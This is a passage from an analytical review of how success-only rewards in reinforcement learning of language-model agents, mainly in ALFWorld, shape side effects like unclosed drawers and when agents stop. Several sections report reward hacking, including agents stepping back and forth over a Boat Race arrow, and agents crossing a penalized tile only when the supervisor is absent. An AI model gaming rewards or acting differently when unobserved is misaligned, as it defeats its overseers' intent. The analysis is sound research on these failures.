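None of these measurements describes the room at the end of an attempt. An agent with a 96% success rate might leave one drawer open in a typical game, or ten, and the published figures would be the same. Open drawers would be easy to count from the logs of finished games. These papers are about improving learning from sparse rewards, so it is not surprising that they don't include this count.

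### Why researchers use the success reward

The most obvious reason to use the game's reward is that the game computes it anyway, so nobody has to label anything. At one minute per attempt, grading the 19,200 attempts in one of Feng and colleagues' runs by hand would take 320 hours.

The success reward is also hard to dispute. Two laboratories that apply the goal predicate to the same final state get the same answer, whereas they might disagree about whether a kitchen is tidy enough. ALFWorld's published scores use the same predicate, so training on this reward directly optimizes the score that other researchers will compare.

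Fei and colleagues' third reason is that a reward with fewer human assumptions carries less risk of reward hacking, where the agent collects reward in a way its designers did not intend. An experiment by Fan and colleagues gives this some support. They replaced their judge with a simple rule that scored a step 0 if it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 otherwise. The agent soon took fewer of the useless steps the rule covered, but it looked around and checked its inventory more, because those actions satisfied the rule. After 60 updates it succeeded in 11.4% of seen games, compared with 37.1% for GRPO without the rule. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap is large.

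That experiment is a reason to be wary of hand-written additions to the reward in general, including well-meant ones about tidiness. For instance, an agent rewarded for every drawer it closes could learn to open and close the same drawer repeatedly. However, keeping the reward simple does not solve the problem of the variables it omits.

### The case against a learned judge

A language model could read the whole attempt and grade it, side effects included. Cost is a weaker objection to this than it used to be, at least for a judge that answers one simple question per step. Fan and colleagues' judge cost less than \$20 per training run and took under 2% of the training time, although they found that a leading language model costs tens to hundreds of times more than their decision model, and is much slower, when both look for errors in written records. The judge also raised GRPO's success rate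 with the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 66.3% to 90.0% in seen rooms. They kept the success reward and asked the judge only about progress, so we can't infer from their gains how well it would grade the state of a room.

A more serious objection is that a judge's ratings can each be sensible and still teach the wrong behavior. Fan and colleagues ran into this in WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent has to find and buy a particular product. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong thing, so the judge rated purchases low and searches high. When they compared all steps with one another, the agent learned to browse more and buy less, although it can't succeed without buying something. They fixed this by comparing each step only with others of the same kind, such as one purchase with another. Someone who knew which actions the task required could have seen the problem in the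 average ratings before training began.

A judge also makes results harder to check than a goal predicate, which anyone with a copy of ALFWorld can rerun. Fan and colleagues use a closed commercial product as their decision model and do not know what data its developer trained it on. A training run also stops if it can't reach the service.

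## Whether the reward is neutral about side effects or works against avoiding them

A reward that doesn't penalize open drawers does not necessarily teach the agent to leave them open. If tidy and untidy successes earn the same return, the reward is neutral and gives the agent no reason to either close a drawer or leave it open. The reward works against tidying only if tidying lowers the return. Which case applies depends on settings that have no obvious connection to tidiness, mainly the discount factor and the step limit.

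### Eight attempts at one game

Suppose the task is to heat a mug and put it on the coffee table, and the agent makes eight attempts from the same starting state. Six succeed and earn 10, and two fail and earn 0. Under GRPO, each success gets an advantage of +0.577 and each failure gets −1.732.

Now suppose that in some of these attempts the agent closes every drawer it searches. GRPO's formula contains only the rewards, so a tidy success gets +0.577 like any other. All actions in an attempt share its advantage, so closing a drawer in a winning attempt becomes more likely, exactly as picking up the mug does, and closing one in a losing attempt becomes less likely. If tidy attempts succeed as often as untidy ones, 75% of the time, the average advantage of closing a drawer is

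$$0.75 \times 0.577 - 0.25 \times 1.732 = 0.$$

The reward is therefore neutral here, but only on average. If the only tidy attempt in a group happens to fail, closing drawers gets an advantage of −1.732 in that update, even though closing them did not cause the failure.

### The same choice with a discount

GiGPO adds a comparison between actions taken from the same state, for which Feng and colleagues use the discounted return from each step onward. The advantage of an action is then

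$$A = A^{E} + \omega A^{S},$$

where $A^{E}$ comes from the comparison between attempts and $A^{S}$ from the comparison between steps. On ALFWorld they set the weight $\omega$ to 1 and the discount factor to 0.95.

Suppose two of the six successful attempts pass through the same state, in which the agent has just opened a drawer and found only a candle. In one, the agent leaves the drawer open. It goes to the countertop, takes the mug, goes to the microwave, heats the mug, goes to the coffee table and puts the mug down. The reward arrives with the sixth command, five steps after the first, so the return is $10 \times 0.95^5 = 7.74$. In the other attempt, the agent closes the drawer and then issues the same six commands, for a return of $10 \times 0.95^6 = 7.35$.

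If the comparison contains just these two steps, each return differs from the mean by 0.19, which is also the standard deviation. Moving on therefore gets a step advantage of +1 and closing the drawer gets −1. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference, so any two unequal returns would give +1 and −1, whether the tidier agent took one extra step or thirty.

Adding the two levels gives $0.577 + 1 = 1.577$ for moving on and $0.577 - 1 = -0.423$ for closing the drawer. Training now makes closing the drawer less likely, even though the attempt succeeded. Feng and colleagues don't specify whether their standard deviation divides by $n$ or $n-1$, but with $n-1$ the value for closing the drawer would still be negative, at about −0.17.

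In the version of GiGPO that skips this division at both levels, each success is 2.5 above the mean reward of 7.5. Moving on gets $2.5 + 0.19 = 2.69$ and closing gets $2.5 - 0.19 = 2.31$, so training reinforces both, but moving on slightly more. With the seven-billion-parameter model, this version succeeded on 90.2% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 90.8% for the version that divides. Much of the pressure against closing in the two-step example therefore comes from the division, a design choice that makes little difference to success.

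### Larger groups

Feng and colleagues found that late in training most groups contained six to eight steps, because the eight attempts had become similar, so comparisons between only two steps are not typical. In these larger groups, the result depends heavily on whether the group includes failures.

The table shows the combined advantage in three cases, using the same returns as before. In the second case, all eight attempts pass through the state with the open drawer. Five move on and succeed, one closes the drawer and succeeds, and two fail. In the third case, seven move on, one closes the drawer, and all eight succeed.

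| Attempts compared at this state | Moving on | Closing the drawer | Gap | Gap without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successes | +1.577 | −0.423 | 2.00 | 0.39 |
| Six successes and two failures | +1.174 | +1.057 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Eight successes | +0.378 | −2.646 | 3.02 | 0.39 |

When some attempts in a group fail, their return of 0 makes the standard deviation large, so the penalty for one extra step is comparatively small. When every attempt succeeds, the comparison between attempts contributes nothing, leaving only speed to compare. This matters more as agents improve and such groups become common. The agent learns nothing from these groups under basic GRPO with only a success reward, but with discounted step comparisons it mostly learns to be quicker.

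The advantage of −2.646 is still an extreme case, because it assumes that the attempts differ only in whether the agent closes the drawer. In real groups, some attempts also take a wrong turn or find the mug sooner. If eight successes came three to ten steps after the shared state, one at each step, the standard deviation of their returns would be about 0.85, and one extra step would lower the advantage by a little under half a unit. The reward would still discourage tidying, but it would also discourage ordinary wandering, which usually wastes more steps.

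Matching states also introduces some noise. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* adds the agent's location and the objects it is holding to fill gaps in ALFWorld's default observations. A program that matches states by their default text could compare an agent that already has the mug with one that doesn't, and the difference in their returns would have little to do with drawers. The step advantage is zero for a state that occurs only once, which was true of fewer than 35% of the groups throughout training.

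### Whether discounting really shortens attempts

The arithmetic shows the direction of the discount's effect, but not whether the effect is large enough to change what agents do. The best test is *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests across several simulated applications. In one of its examples, the agent has to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off the other alarms.

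The method reruns the task's success checks after every turn and rewards the agent for each newly passed check. With a discount factor of 1, a turn that changes none of the checked facts gets the same credit as the turn after it. The agent can therefore read the list of alarms before changing one without losing credit, and it would also lose none for a tidying action that didn't change the checks' results.

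With a discount factor of 0.95, the trained agents took 9% fewer turns than GRPO agents at four billion parameters and 20% fewer at nine billion. Removing the discount, by setting the factor to 1, made their attempts about as long as GRPO's but raised the share of completed tasks by about 3 points at four billion parameters, 10 at nine billion and 13 at 35 billion. Agents trained with the discount did worse mainly on medium and hard tasks, because they had learned to skip steps that those tasks required.

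This makes it more plausible that discounting would also remove tidying. If agents drop steps they need for the reward, they have even less reason to keep steps that never increase it. But Ma and colleagues didn't look at tidying, and AppWorld is quite different from a simulated kitchen.

A weaker discount seems to have a weaker effect. *IterResearch* (2025), which trains agents to search for information, uses a discount factor of 0.995 and reports that attempts were 5.7% shorter on average, with no explicit length penalty.

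*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) reports both success rates and action counts on ALFWorld. Its method, AgentPRM, trains one model to predict an action's discounted return, then trains the agent to choose actions with high predicted returns. The agent is a three-billion-parameter Llama model, and each game allows at most 30 actions.

| Agent | Success | Average actions |
|---|---|---|
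| Before reinforcement learning | 64.9% | 14.9 |
| After round 1 | 73.9% | 14.0 |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 12.6 |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 12.7 |

Choudhury doesn't specify whether the average game lengths include failed games, so the drop of about 15% may not mean that the agent learned to win faster. If failed games are included and each used all 30 actions, the successful games would have averaged 6.7 actions before training and 10.4 after it. That could happen, since the agent was learning to win games it used to lose, and those are probably harder. But the assumption is doubtful, because it implies that a model Choudhury trained only by imitation won its games in 4.6 actions on average, barely more than the shortest games require. The true change in the length of successful games is probably somewhere between the 15% drop and this increase.

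A clear fall in the length of successful games would not show that the agent had stopped tidying, because an agent that correctly guesses the mug's location also opens fewer drawers and finishes sooner. To separate the two causes, someone would have to count the closing actions in games that the agent won both before and after training.

### The step limit

Like discounting, the usual limit of 50 steps creates time pressure, so tidying can reduce the agent's expected reward even when the discount factor is 1.

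In the living room with 21 drawers, for example, going to a drawer and opening it takes two commands, so an agent can search all 21 in 42 steps and have eight of its 50 steps left for the rest of the task. An agent that also closed each drawer would need 63 steps. It would run out of time after searching 16 drawers and fail any game in which the object was in one of the last five.

Closing a drawer may also add a second step later, because in ALFWorld the agent sees what is in an open drawer on arrival but has to reopen a closed one. This could matter because trained agents often return to places they have already visited. If these extra steps lowered the success rate from 75% to 70%, the expected reward would fall by 0.5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, more than the 0.39 lost to the discount in the earlier example.

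However, well-trained agents finish most games well before the limit. It probably matters most early in training, when attempts are long, and in rooms with a lot of furniture to search.

### What happens to habits when the reward is neutral

Even without time pressure, the agent's habits may change during training with a neutral reward. The penalty for drifting from the starting model is the main part of the objective that could preserve them.

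Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, analyzes this for rewards of 1 and 0. Without the penalty, every policy that always succeeds has the same expected reward. A policy that repeats a single successful attempt forever scores as well as one that produces every kind of success. With the penalty, the best possible policy gives an attempt $y$ a probability proportional to

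$$a(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $a(y)$ is its probability under the starting model, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Two successes have the same reward, so training multiplies both by the same factor and their ratio does not change. If the starting model closes its drawers in 20% of its successes, the ideal trained model does so too. The penalty preserves untidy habits just as faithfully.

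Real training often falls short of this ideal because a model can't represent every distribution, so it may have to trade success against keeping the original proportions. In a toy example, Dymetman compares a policy that succeeds 93% of the time and almost keeps those proportions with one that succeeds 98% of the time but produces the same successful output on 88% of its attempts. When the penalty is weak, the second policy scores higher. An agent could similarly lose its tidying habits as training slightly raises its success rate.

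The penalty also gives little protection when tidying lowers the return. In the earlier example, closing the drawer lowers the return by 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\beta = 0.01$, Dymetman's formula would reduce the probability of the tidy continuation relative to the untidy one by a factor of about $e^{3.9}$, or nearly 50. Feng and colleagues also use a coefficient of 0.01, but their objective scales rewards differently, so the factor of 50 does not carry over directly.

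Some training runs have no such penalty. *From Trajectories to Prefixes* turns it off for ALFWorld, and Ma and colleagues leave it out on AppWorld. Choudhury keeps a penalty but measures drift from the previous round's agent, so small changes can build up across rounds.

Without the penalty, habits can shift even when all successes earn the same reward. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the more common of two equally good outcomes can crowd out the other. In their simplified model, the probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ of two outcomes with advantages $a_i$ and $a_j$ change according to

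$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

If two outcomes have equal, positive advantages, the probability of the more likely one grows faster. In an experiment on a two-dimensional grid with several equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one of them.

Suppose an agent starts with 40% untidy successes, 20% tidy successes and 40% failures. According to this equation, the tidy share of successes will have dropped from a third to about a fifth by the time failures have fallen to 5%. The decline slows as failures become rare, because the advantage of a success shrinks toward zero. It also depends on the agent having an alternative that is worse than either kind of success. If the agent could only close the drawer or move on, and both led to success equally often, neither would have an average advantage and the expected change would be zero.

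The same drift would make a model tidier if it usually closed its drawers at the start, so the drift is not inherently biased toward mess. If closing drawers and leaving them open start out about equally common, chance can decide which habit takes over. Once an agent stops closing drawers altogether, training has no examples of closing to reinforce, so the habit is unlikely to come back.

### How rarely trained agents close things

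*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) comes close to showing what condition a room is in after a trained agent has acted in it. It records and counts every command from two 1.5-billion-parameter agents over 128 ALFWorld games in familiar rooms. One agent was trained with GiGPO, and the other with PPO and a penalty for actions that lead to an observation the agent has already had.

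| | GiGPO agent | PPO agent with repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 1,883 | 1,584 |
| Attempts to open something | 95 | 171 |
| Closing and looking around, combined | 3 | 2 |
| Success rate | 89.1% | 95.3% |

The third row is the total minus the listed action types, and the total also includes closing and looking around. The GiGPO agent closed something at most three times in 128 games. About 94 of its attempts to open something were valid, so it left at least 91 drawers, cabinets or other receptacles open, roughly 0.7 per game. The other agent left at least 168 open, or about 1.3 per game. It searched more widely and succeeded more often, and apparently left more receptacles open as a result.

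These agents clearly don't tidy up as they go, but training may not have caused this. The paper doesn't give the same counts for the model before training, and that model may have closed hardly anything either. Some of the open receptacles were also where the task required the agent to put an object, and the game ended before the agent could close them. Counts for the untrained model, and for agents trained with discount factors of 0.95 and 1, would largely settle the question.

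### A general result about omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) argues more generally that leaving something out of an objective is worse than neutral. It models a world with several attributes that a person cares about. More of each attribute is better, but a shared constraint prevents all of them from being high at once. A robot optimizes a proxy, an objective that covers only some of the attributes.

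"Consequences of Misaligned AI" first proves that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy covers. This would increase the proxy, so the robot could not yet have reached its best state. In one of the paper's examples, a recommendation system optimizes advertising revenue and engagement. Overall value rises at first, then falls as the system reduces content diversity and community well-being.

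The second theorem gives conditions under which the person's welfare eventually falls below any given level. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains.

In a household game, steps are the natural shared resource, since a step used to close a drawer can't be used to heat the mug. But the theorem's assumptions only partly fit this setting.

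| Assumption | Discount factor 1 | Discount factor 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| More of what the proxy covers always raises its value | No, because success is all or nothing | Roughly, because earlier success earns more |
| Omitted attributes use up the shared resource | Only if the step limit matters | True of closing drawers, but not of leaving things alone |
| Optimization continues to the best possible value | Not in a normal training run | Not in a normal training run |
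| Omitted attributes can fall low enough to outweigh the gains | Unlikely in ALFWorld | Unlikely in ALFWorld |

With a discount factor of 1 and plenty of time, the proof fails at its central step. The agent already gets the maximum reward, so saving time by not tidying can't increase it, and a fully optimized agent could be tidy or untidy. With a discount factor below 1, saving time raises the return, so a fully optimized agent would never spend a step purely on tidying. A penalty for open drawers could reverse this if it lowered the return more than the delay from closing them did.

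However, the discount would not push the room all the way to its messiest possible state. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, every attribute competes with the others, so keeping one high always means giving up some of another. In a house, some of the best ways to avoid side effects take no extra steps. Opening an unnecessary drawer or moving a plate unrelated to the task does take a step, so the discount discourages those actions as well as closing a drawer. Its net effect could be to make the room messier or tidier.

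The damage an agent can do in ALFWorld is also limited and mostly reversible, so the arbitrarily bad outcomes the theorem predicts can't occur there. The prediction would fit better in a real kitchen, where an agent might save a step by leaving the stove on.

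## Stopping at success: what the environment does and what the agent learns

A discount can push an agent to reach the goal sooner, but in ALFWorld the agent never decides when to stop. The game ends on the command that makes the goal predicate true. That is only one of three things people might mean when they describe an agent as stopping at the goal:

- The environment ends the attempt as soon as the goal predicate is true.
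- The agent issues a stop action, because training rewarded it for doing so.
- The agent tends to treat a met goal as the end of its duties, even where it could carry on and the user would want it to.

A disposition to stop at success is a stable tendency to do so across settings, including ones unlike the training environment. In ALFWorld's logs, the environment ends the game, so the logs are not evidence that the agent has this disposition.

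### How an ALFWorld game ends

In one walkthrough printed by Shridhar and colleagues, the player needs to put a clean cloth in the bathtub. When the player does so, the game prints "You won!" and the walkthrough ends. The player has no command for ending the game. *StateAct* (2024), which has language models keep track of the game's state as they play, lists commands for moving around, opening, closing, putting, taking, cooling, heating and using things, but none for stopping. A turn printed in *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* offers the agent 13 valid commands, such as going to a bed or taking a pencil from a shelf, and none of them would end the attempt.

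ALFWorld's text games run on an engine called TextWorld. According to the *Envs* page of TextWorld's documentation, commands have no effect once a game is done, unless the training program has turned on automatic resets, in which case the next call starts a new game. A game is also done when the agent runs out of steps. The documentation for Gym, a standard interface between learning programs and environments, describes ending an attempt when it succeeds as a normal option, alongside ending it after a crash or a fixed number of steps.

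Training therefore never includes a state that comes after success. Leaving out clipping and the drift penalty, one rollout moves the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the text the model sees at step $t$, $a_t$ is the command it writes, $A_t$ is the advantage of that command and $T$ is the last step. The goal predicate is false at every $h_t$ in this sum, since otherwise the game would already have ended. So the sum has no term for closing the drawer after the task is complete, whether positive or negative. Training can still change what the model would do in that situation, because the same parameters produce all of its behavior, but any such change has to carry over from situations before success.

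A model can learn to recognize success without ever choosing to stop. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* prompts the model to predict the next observation and consider whether the proposed action completes the task. The game itself signals success, so an agent doesn't have to judge whether the task is complete.

*EfficientSkill* (2026) shows how far an agent can rely on that announcement. It compresses the written instructions that an agent carries from task to task, and prints part of the 656-word version it produced for Gemini 3.8 Flash on ALFWorld. One line reads, "Only the movable object that ends up on the final receptacle matters." The agent is to fetch a second object only if the first did not complete the goal. If putting an object down doesn't complete the goal, the agent should take it back and work through a list of alternatives. With these instructions,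 the agent passed 93.6% of test games and wrote 79.7% fewer tokens. The instructions came from compressing text, not from reinforcement learning, and are for a version of the game that doesn't accept `use` or `look`. Still, the strategy makes sense wherever the environment ends the game at success, because the agent can guess and find out from the game whether it has finished.

### An object in a drawer

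Suppose the task is to put a pencil in a drawer. *SCOPE* includes a set of planning rules written so that each action matches one ALFWorld command. Under these rules, the agent can put object $o$ into receptacle $r$ only if

$$\text{holds}(o) \wedge \text{at}(r) \wedge \big(\neg\,\text{openable}(r) \vee \text{opened}(r)\big),$$

where $\vee$ means "or". The agent must be holding the object and standing at the receptacle, which must either have no door or be open. The action moves the object and empties the agent's hand, but it leaves the drawer as it was.

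The drawer is therefore still open when the game ends, as in the toilet paper game described earlier. The agent can't make another action come last, because it has to be holding the object to clean, heat or cool it. In a task with two pencils, the agent could close the drawer after putting the first one away, but it would have to open it again for the second.

So no policy can win this game and leave the destination drawer closed. The agent can close every other drawer it searched, using the extra steps already described.

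*Code Models are Zero-shot Precondition Reasoners*, however, doesn't list an open receptacle among the preconditions for putting something down. If that list were complete, an agent could put the pencil into a closed drawer and would have no reason to open it. The stricter rule, that the drawer must be open, is more likely to be right, because the game rules in *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* also require it.

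Because the agent can't close the destination, a fair measure of neglect would leave it out and count only the drawers and cabinets that the agent opened, found no use for and walked away from.

### An object under a lamp

The lamp case is less clear. The task is to examine an alarm clock with a desk lamp, and the player wins by having the clock in hand and the lamp switched on. These steps can happen in either order, and in some recorded games the player switches the lamp on first and wins by picking up the clock. In a tidier attempt, the player could switch the lamp on, switch it off again, and only then pick up the clock.

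Whether this would win depends on two rules. The first determines what happens when the player enters `use desklamp 1` a second time. In the rules from *SCOPE*, the action toggles the lamp, so a second use switches it off. The game still offers the command once the lamp is on, which is consistent with that rule but doesn't prove it. But the ALFWorld paper's reply templates and task description mention only turning a lamp on.

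The other is whether the goal predicate requires the lamp to be on at that moment or only that the player has used it at some point. The second is plausible because ALFWorld treats heat similarly. A mug that has been in the microwave doesn't cool down on the way to the cabinet.

| A second `use` | What the goal checks | Can the agent win with the lamp off? |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Either | No |
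| Switches the lamp off | The lamp is on now | No |
| Switches the lamp off | The player has used the lamp | Yes, by picking up the clock last |

The ALFWorld paper doesn't settle which row is correct, but a short test could. In a bedroom with the clock and the lamp on the same desk, a tester could go to the desk, enter `use desklamp 1` twice and take the clock. If this wins the game, either the lamp was off and the goal counts past use, or the second `use` did nothing. To find out which, the tester would have to check in the game's stored state whether the lamp was on.

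Even in the most favorable case, the agent can't return the clock to where it was, because it must be holding the clock when the game ends.

### When the agent has to declare that it has finished

In ALFRED, the agent decides when to stop. Shridhar and colleagues gave it 13 actions: five for moving and looking around, seven for handling objects, and Stop, which ends the attempt. They judge success by the room's final state. An attempt also ends if it exceeds 1,000 steps, a generous limit given that the demonstrations average about 50, or if more than 10 actions fail.

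This removes the obstacle in the drawer case. The agent can put the pencil in the drawer, close it and stop, and the pencil will still be there when the evaluation runs.

It probably doesn't help with the lamp. The rendered rooms have separate actions for switching things on and off, and AI2-THOR's *object state changes*, a page of documentation for the simulator, describes how the simulator records which of the two states each lamp is in. The difficulty is the goal itself. If success depends on the final state and the goal needs a lit lamp, an agent that switches the lamp off before stopping will fail. To allow it, the goal would have to refer to the past:

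$$\exists t \le T:\; \text{lampOn}(s_t) \wedge \text{holding}(\text{clock}, s_t),$$

which means that at some step $t$, up to the final step $T$, the lamp was on while the agent held the clock. The agent could then switch off the lamp, return the clock to the desk and stop.

The ALFRED agents learned by imitation, so they had to learn when to stop from the demonstrations, and they didn't learn it very well. Some heated an egg several times because they had lost track of what they had already done. One version was also trained to estimate its progress through the task, and ALFRED suggests that this may have helped it predict when to stop.

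With a success reward, the agent would learn when to stop by trial and error. Suppose eight attempts at a task all end with Stop, but two stop before the goal is met. GRPO gives the six successes a positive advantage and the two failures a negative one. Training then makes Stop more likely in situations where the goal was met and less likely in those where it wasn't. The agent doesn't learn this distinction in ALFWorld because it never has to make it.

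The harder case is an agent that isn't sure. Say it believes with probability $q$ that the goal is met. If it stops now, it expects a reward of $q$. It could instead spend one step checking, and if something turned out to be wrong, spend three more putting it right. With discount factor $\gamma$, checking is worth

$$\gamma\,\big[\,q + (1-q)\,\gamma^{3}\,\big].$$

At $\gamma = 0.95$ and $q = 0.8$, checking is worth 0.92, so it is better than stopping. At $q = 0.99$ it is worth 0.95, so stopping is better. The break-even point is about 94% confidence. With $\gamma = 1$, checking is worth 1 whatever the agent believes, so it is better than stopping whenever the agent has any doubt.

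All of this checking concerns the goal predicate. An agent that is certain the pencil is in the drawer gets a reward of 1 for stopping now. If it closes the drawer first, it gets 1 without a discount and 0.95 with one. A success reward can therefore teach an agent to be careful about whether it has finished, while leaving it indifferent to closing the drawer, or slightly averse to it if rewards are discounted. Having the agent declare completion gives it a chance to tidy up first, but it needs a reason to do so beyond the success reward.

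ALFRED's own efficiency score has a similar effect, though the researchers used it only for evaluation. It multiplies success by

$$\frac{L^*}{\max(L^*, \hat{L})},$$

where $L^*$ is the length of the demonstration and $\hat{L}$ the length of the agent's attempt. If the demonstration takes 50 steps and the agent takes 50 and then three more to tidy up, its score falls from 1 to 0.94. An agent that finished the task in 47 steps could use the other three for tidying and lose nothing, which makes this gentler than a discount.

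Researchers can also add a declaration to ALFWorld through the prompt. *ADaPT* (2023), which has language models split up tasks when they need to, includes an example in which the agent has to look at a tomato using a desk lamp. The agent confirms that it is carrying the tomato, checks what is on the desk, switches on the lamp and writes "Task completed!" If a training program gave the success reward only after such a declaration, the agent would have to learn when to make one. But a model given this example has already seen a declaration immediately after success, with the lamp still on, and might copy that pattern before any reward reinforced it.

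### What the agent would do if the game went on

To find out what an ALFWorld agent has learned about finishing a task, researchers would have to keep the game running after the agent succeeds. At least three accounts of what training has done are plausible, and they predict different behavior after the agent puts the pencil in the drawer.

| What training did | Prediction if the game continues |
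|---|---|
| It taught the agent how to reach goals and nothing about what comes afterward | Arbitrary continuation, such as more searching or taking the pencil out again |
| It taught the agent that a met goal ends its duties | Immediate stopping, with the drawer left open |
| It left the original model's habits after success mostly intact | The agent closes the drawer if the original model would have, then stops |

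The agent may well continue arbitrarily after success, because during training every prompt with a task and a list of valid commands required another step toward the goal. The prompt would look much the same after success, so the agent might well look for a second pencil. It could also undo its own work, like the agent that put a roll of toilet paper in the drawer, took it out and put it back.

The prediction that an agent will stop immediately after succeeding is hard to test because ALFWorld has no stop command. A tester could add one, but a trained agent might ignore it because it had never used it. The original model could also stop at once, since chat models have had plenty of practice ending replies when they have answered the question. Only a difference between the trained agent and the original model would point to reinforcement learning as the cause. Stopping at the first success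 also wouldn't show that an agent aims only for "good enough", because a success reward doesn't increase after that point and an agent seeking the highest possible reward could stop there too.

Training might weaken the agent's habit of tidying up, though the hopeful prediction is that the habit remains. If discounting has made the agent less likely to close drawers during a search, it could also make the agent somewhat less likely to close them after success, because the two situations look very similar.

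A reasonable test would start the original model and the trained one in the same finished rooms, give each ten more steps and record what they do. The tester would have to change the rule that ends the game, since TextWorld ignores commands once the game ends. The reply to the winning command should be an ordinary one, such as "You put the pencil in the drawer", because "You won!" would suggest that nothing was left to do. The best thing to measure is whether the agent closes the destination drawer, which is right in front of it and takes one command to close. Many of these agents see only their last two observations and actions, so they may have no record of a drawer they opened twenty steps ago.

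It would also help to run the test both with the original instruction and with an added request to leave the room tidy. An agent that closes the drawer only when asked may not have known that anyone wanted it closed. If the agent stops immediately despite the request, and the original model would have complied, that is much better evidence that it has learned to treat success as the end of its duties.

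The ALFWorld training results described so far can't distinguish between these predictions, because the games end at success. The nearest evidence comes from Ma and colleagues' AppWorld agents, which were trained with a discount and learned to skip steps that harder tasks required. They skipped these steps while doing the task, so their behavior is weak evidence of what they would do after completing it.

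## Experiments that train agents on incomplete rewards

ALFWorld papers rarely measure anything the reward omits, so the nearest evidence comes from other environments. The most useful experiments also score what the reward omits, without using that score in training, and track how it changes as the reward rises.

### Gridworlds with a hidden score

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rewrote nine small games from AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 test suite, as text. The agent sees a grid of characters and moves up, down, left or right for at most 50 steps. Several games have both a visible reward and a hidden score that reflects what the designers wanted.

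They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on four of the games. In two of these, the hidden score differs from the visible reward:

- In Absent Supervisor, the shortest path to the goal crosses a penalized tile. The visible reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always includes it.
- In Boat Race, the agent earns visible reward by entering arrow tiles in the right direction. The hidden score measures progress around the track, so stepping back and forth over one arrow earns visible reward but gets the agent nowhere.

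| Game and model size | Visible, before | Hidden, before | Visible, after | Hidden, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion | −50 | −56 | about 25 | about 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | −62.5 | −62.5 | about 40 | about 25 |
| Boat Race, 7 billion | −24 | −23 | about 22 | about 0 |
| Boat Race, 14 billion | −35 | −29 | about 22 | about 0 |

The 7-billion-parameter row for Absent Supervisor covers only two of the three training runs because the third stalled. The 14-billion-parameter runs on these two games stopped before they fully converged.

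Çağatan and Zhao conclude that training on the visible reward fails to improve hidden safety performance, but in their results the hidden score rose in both games as the agents got better at moving around the grid. Training also widened the gap between the visible and hidden scores from at most 7 points to between 15 and 22.

Sokoban is the game closest to the subject of side effects. The agent has to push a box out of its way and may leave it where nobody can move it back. Çağatan and Zhao used the game only to test four larger off-the-shelf models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B-Thinking, and did not train any model on it. Average visible rewards ranged from 32 to 42, and hidden scores were 6 to 10 points lower.

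The gap was exactly 10 points in three of the 20 batches of Sokoban games, and never larger. This would fit a maximum penalty of 10 for a stuck box. If that was the penalty, even GPT-5-mini, which had the smallest gap, left the box stuck in at least 64% of its games. However, the prompt gave the models no goal and no hint that the box mattered. The result shows that capable models cause irreversible side effects when the prompt doesn't mention them, but not whether training on a reward makes this more common.

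### Whether early competence blocks exploration

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the gap to a failure of exploration. In their view, the model is competent enough from the start to head for the nearest reward, so it settles on a shortcut before trying the safe alternative. If this is right, agents that explored more should behave better.

The starting scores count against this explanation. Before training, every model scored near the floor on all four games. In Absent Supervisor, an agent scores −50 if it wanders for 50 steps without reaching the goal. The models may still have understood the grid in some sense.

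In Boat Race, exploration might not have helped anyway. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completes laps without any extra training, for a hidden score of 48.4 and a visible reward of 24.1. The trained models got about 22 by stepping back and forth. In the original game, entering an arrow tile in the right direction earns 3 points and every step costs 1. A lap has eight steps and four arrows, while stepping back and forth over one arrow takes two steps:

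$$\frac{4\times 3-8}{8} = 0.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{3-2}{2} = 0.5 \text{ points per step.}$$

Either strategy would earn about 25 over 50 steps, which fits the published scores well. If the text version uses the same values, racing and going nowhere earn the same visible reward, so even an agent that had tried both equally often would have no reason to prefer laps.

In Absent Supervisor, the visible reward is higher for the shortcut across the penalized tile whenever the supervisor is away. Even an agent that knew both paths would take the shortcut then, so exploration could improve its behavior only when the supervisor is present.

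The 14-billion-parameter model seems to have made that improvement. In the original game, the goal is worth 50 points, the penalty is 30 and the supervisor is present half the time, so an agent that always took the shortcut would average less than 35 in visible reward and less than 20 in hidden score. The model reached about 40 and 25, so it must have taken the safe path in some games. The figures fit an agent that goes around the tile when the supervisor is present and crosses it otherwise. Such an agent would have discovered the safe path but learned to take it only when the visible reward penalizes crossing the tile.

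Çağatan and Zhao also tried several ways to make the agents explore or learn from finer feedback:

- GiGPO, which compares individual steps, produced the same behavior as GRPO.
- A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it.
- Showing the agent its last ten steps instead of two made no difference.
- A small bonus for varied output had almost no effect, and a bonus ten times larger made the output incoherent.

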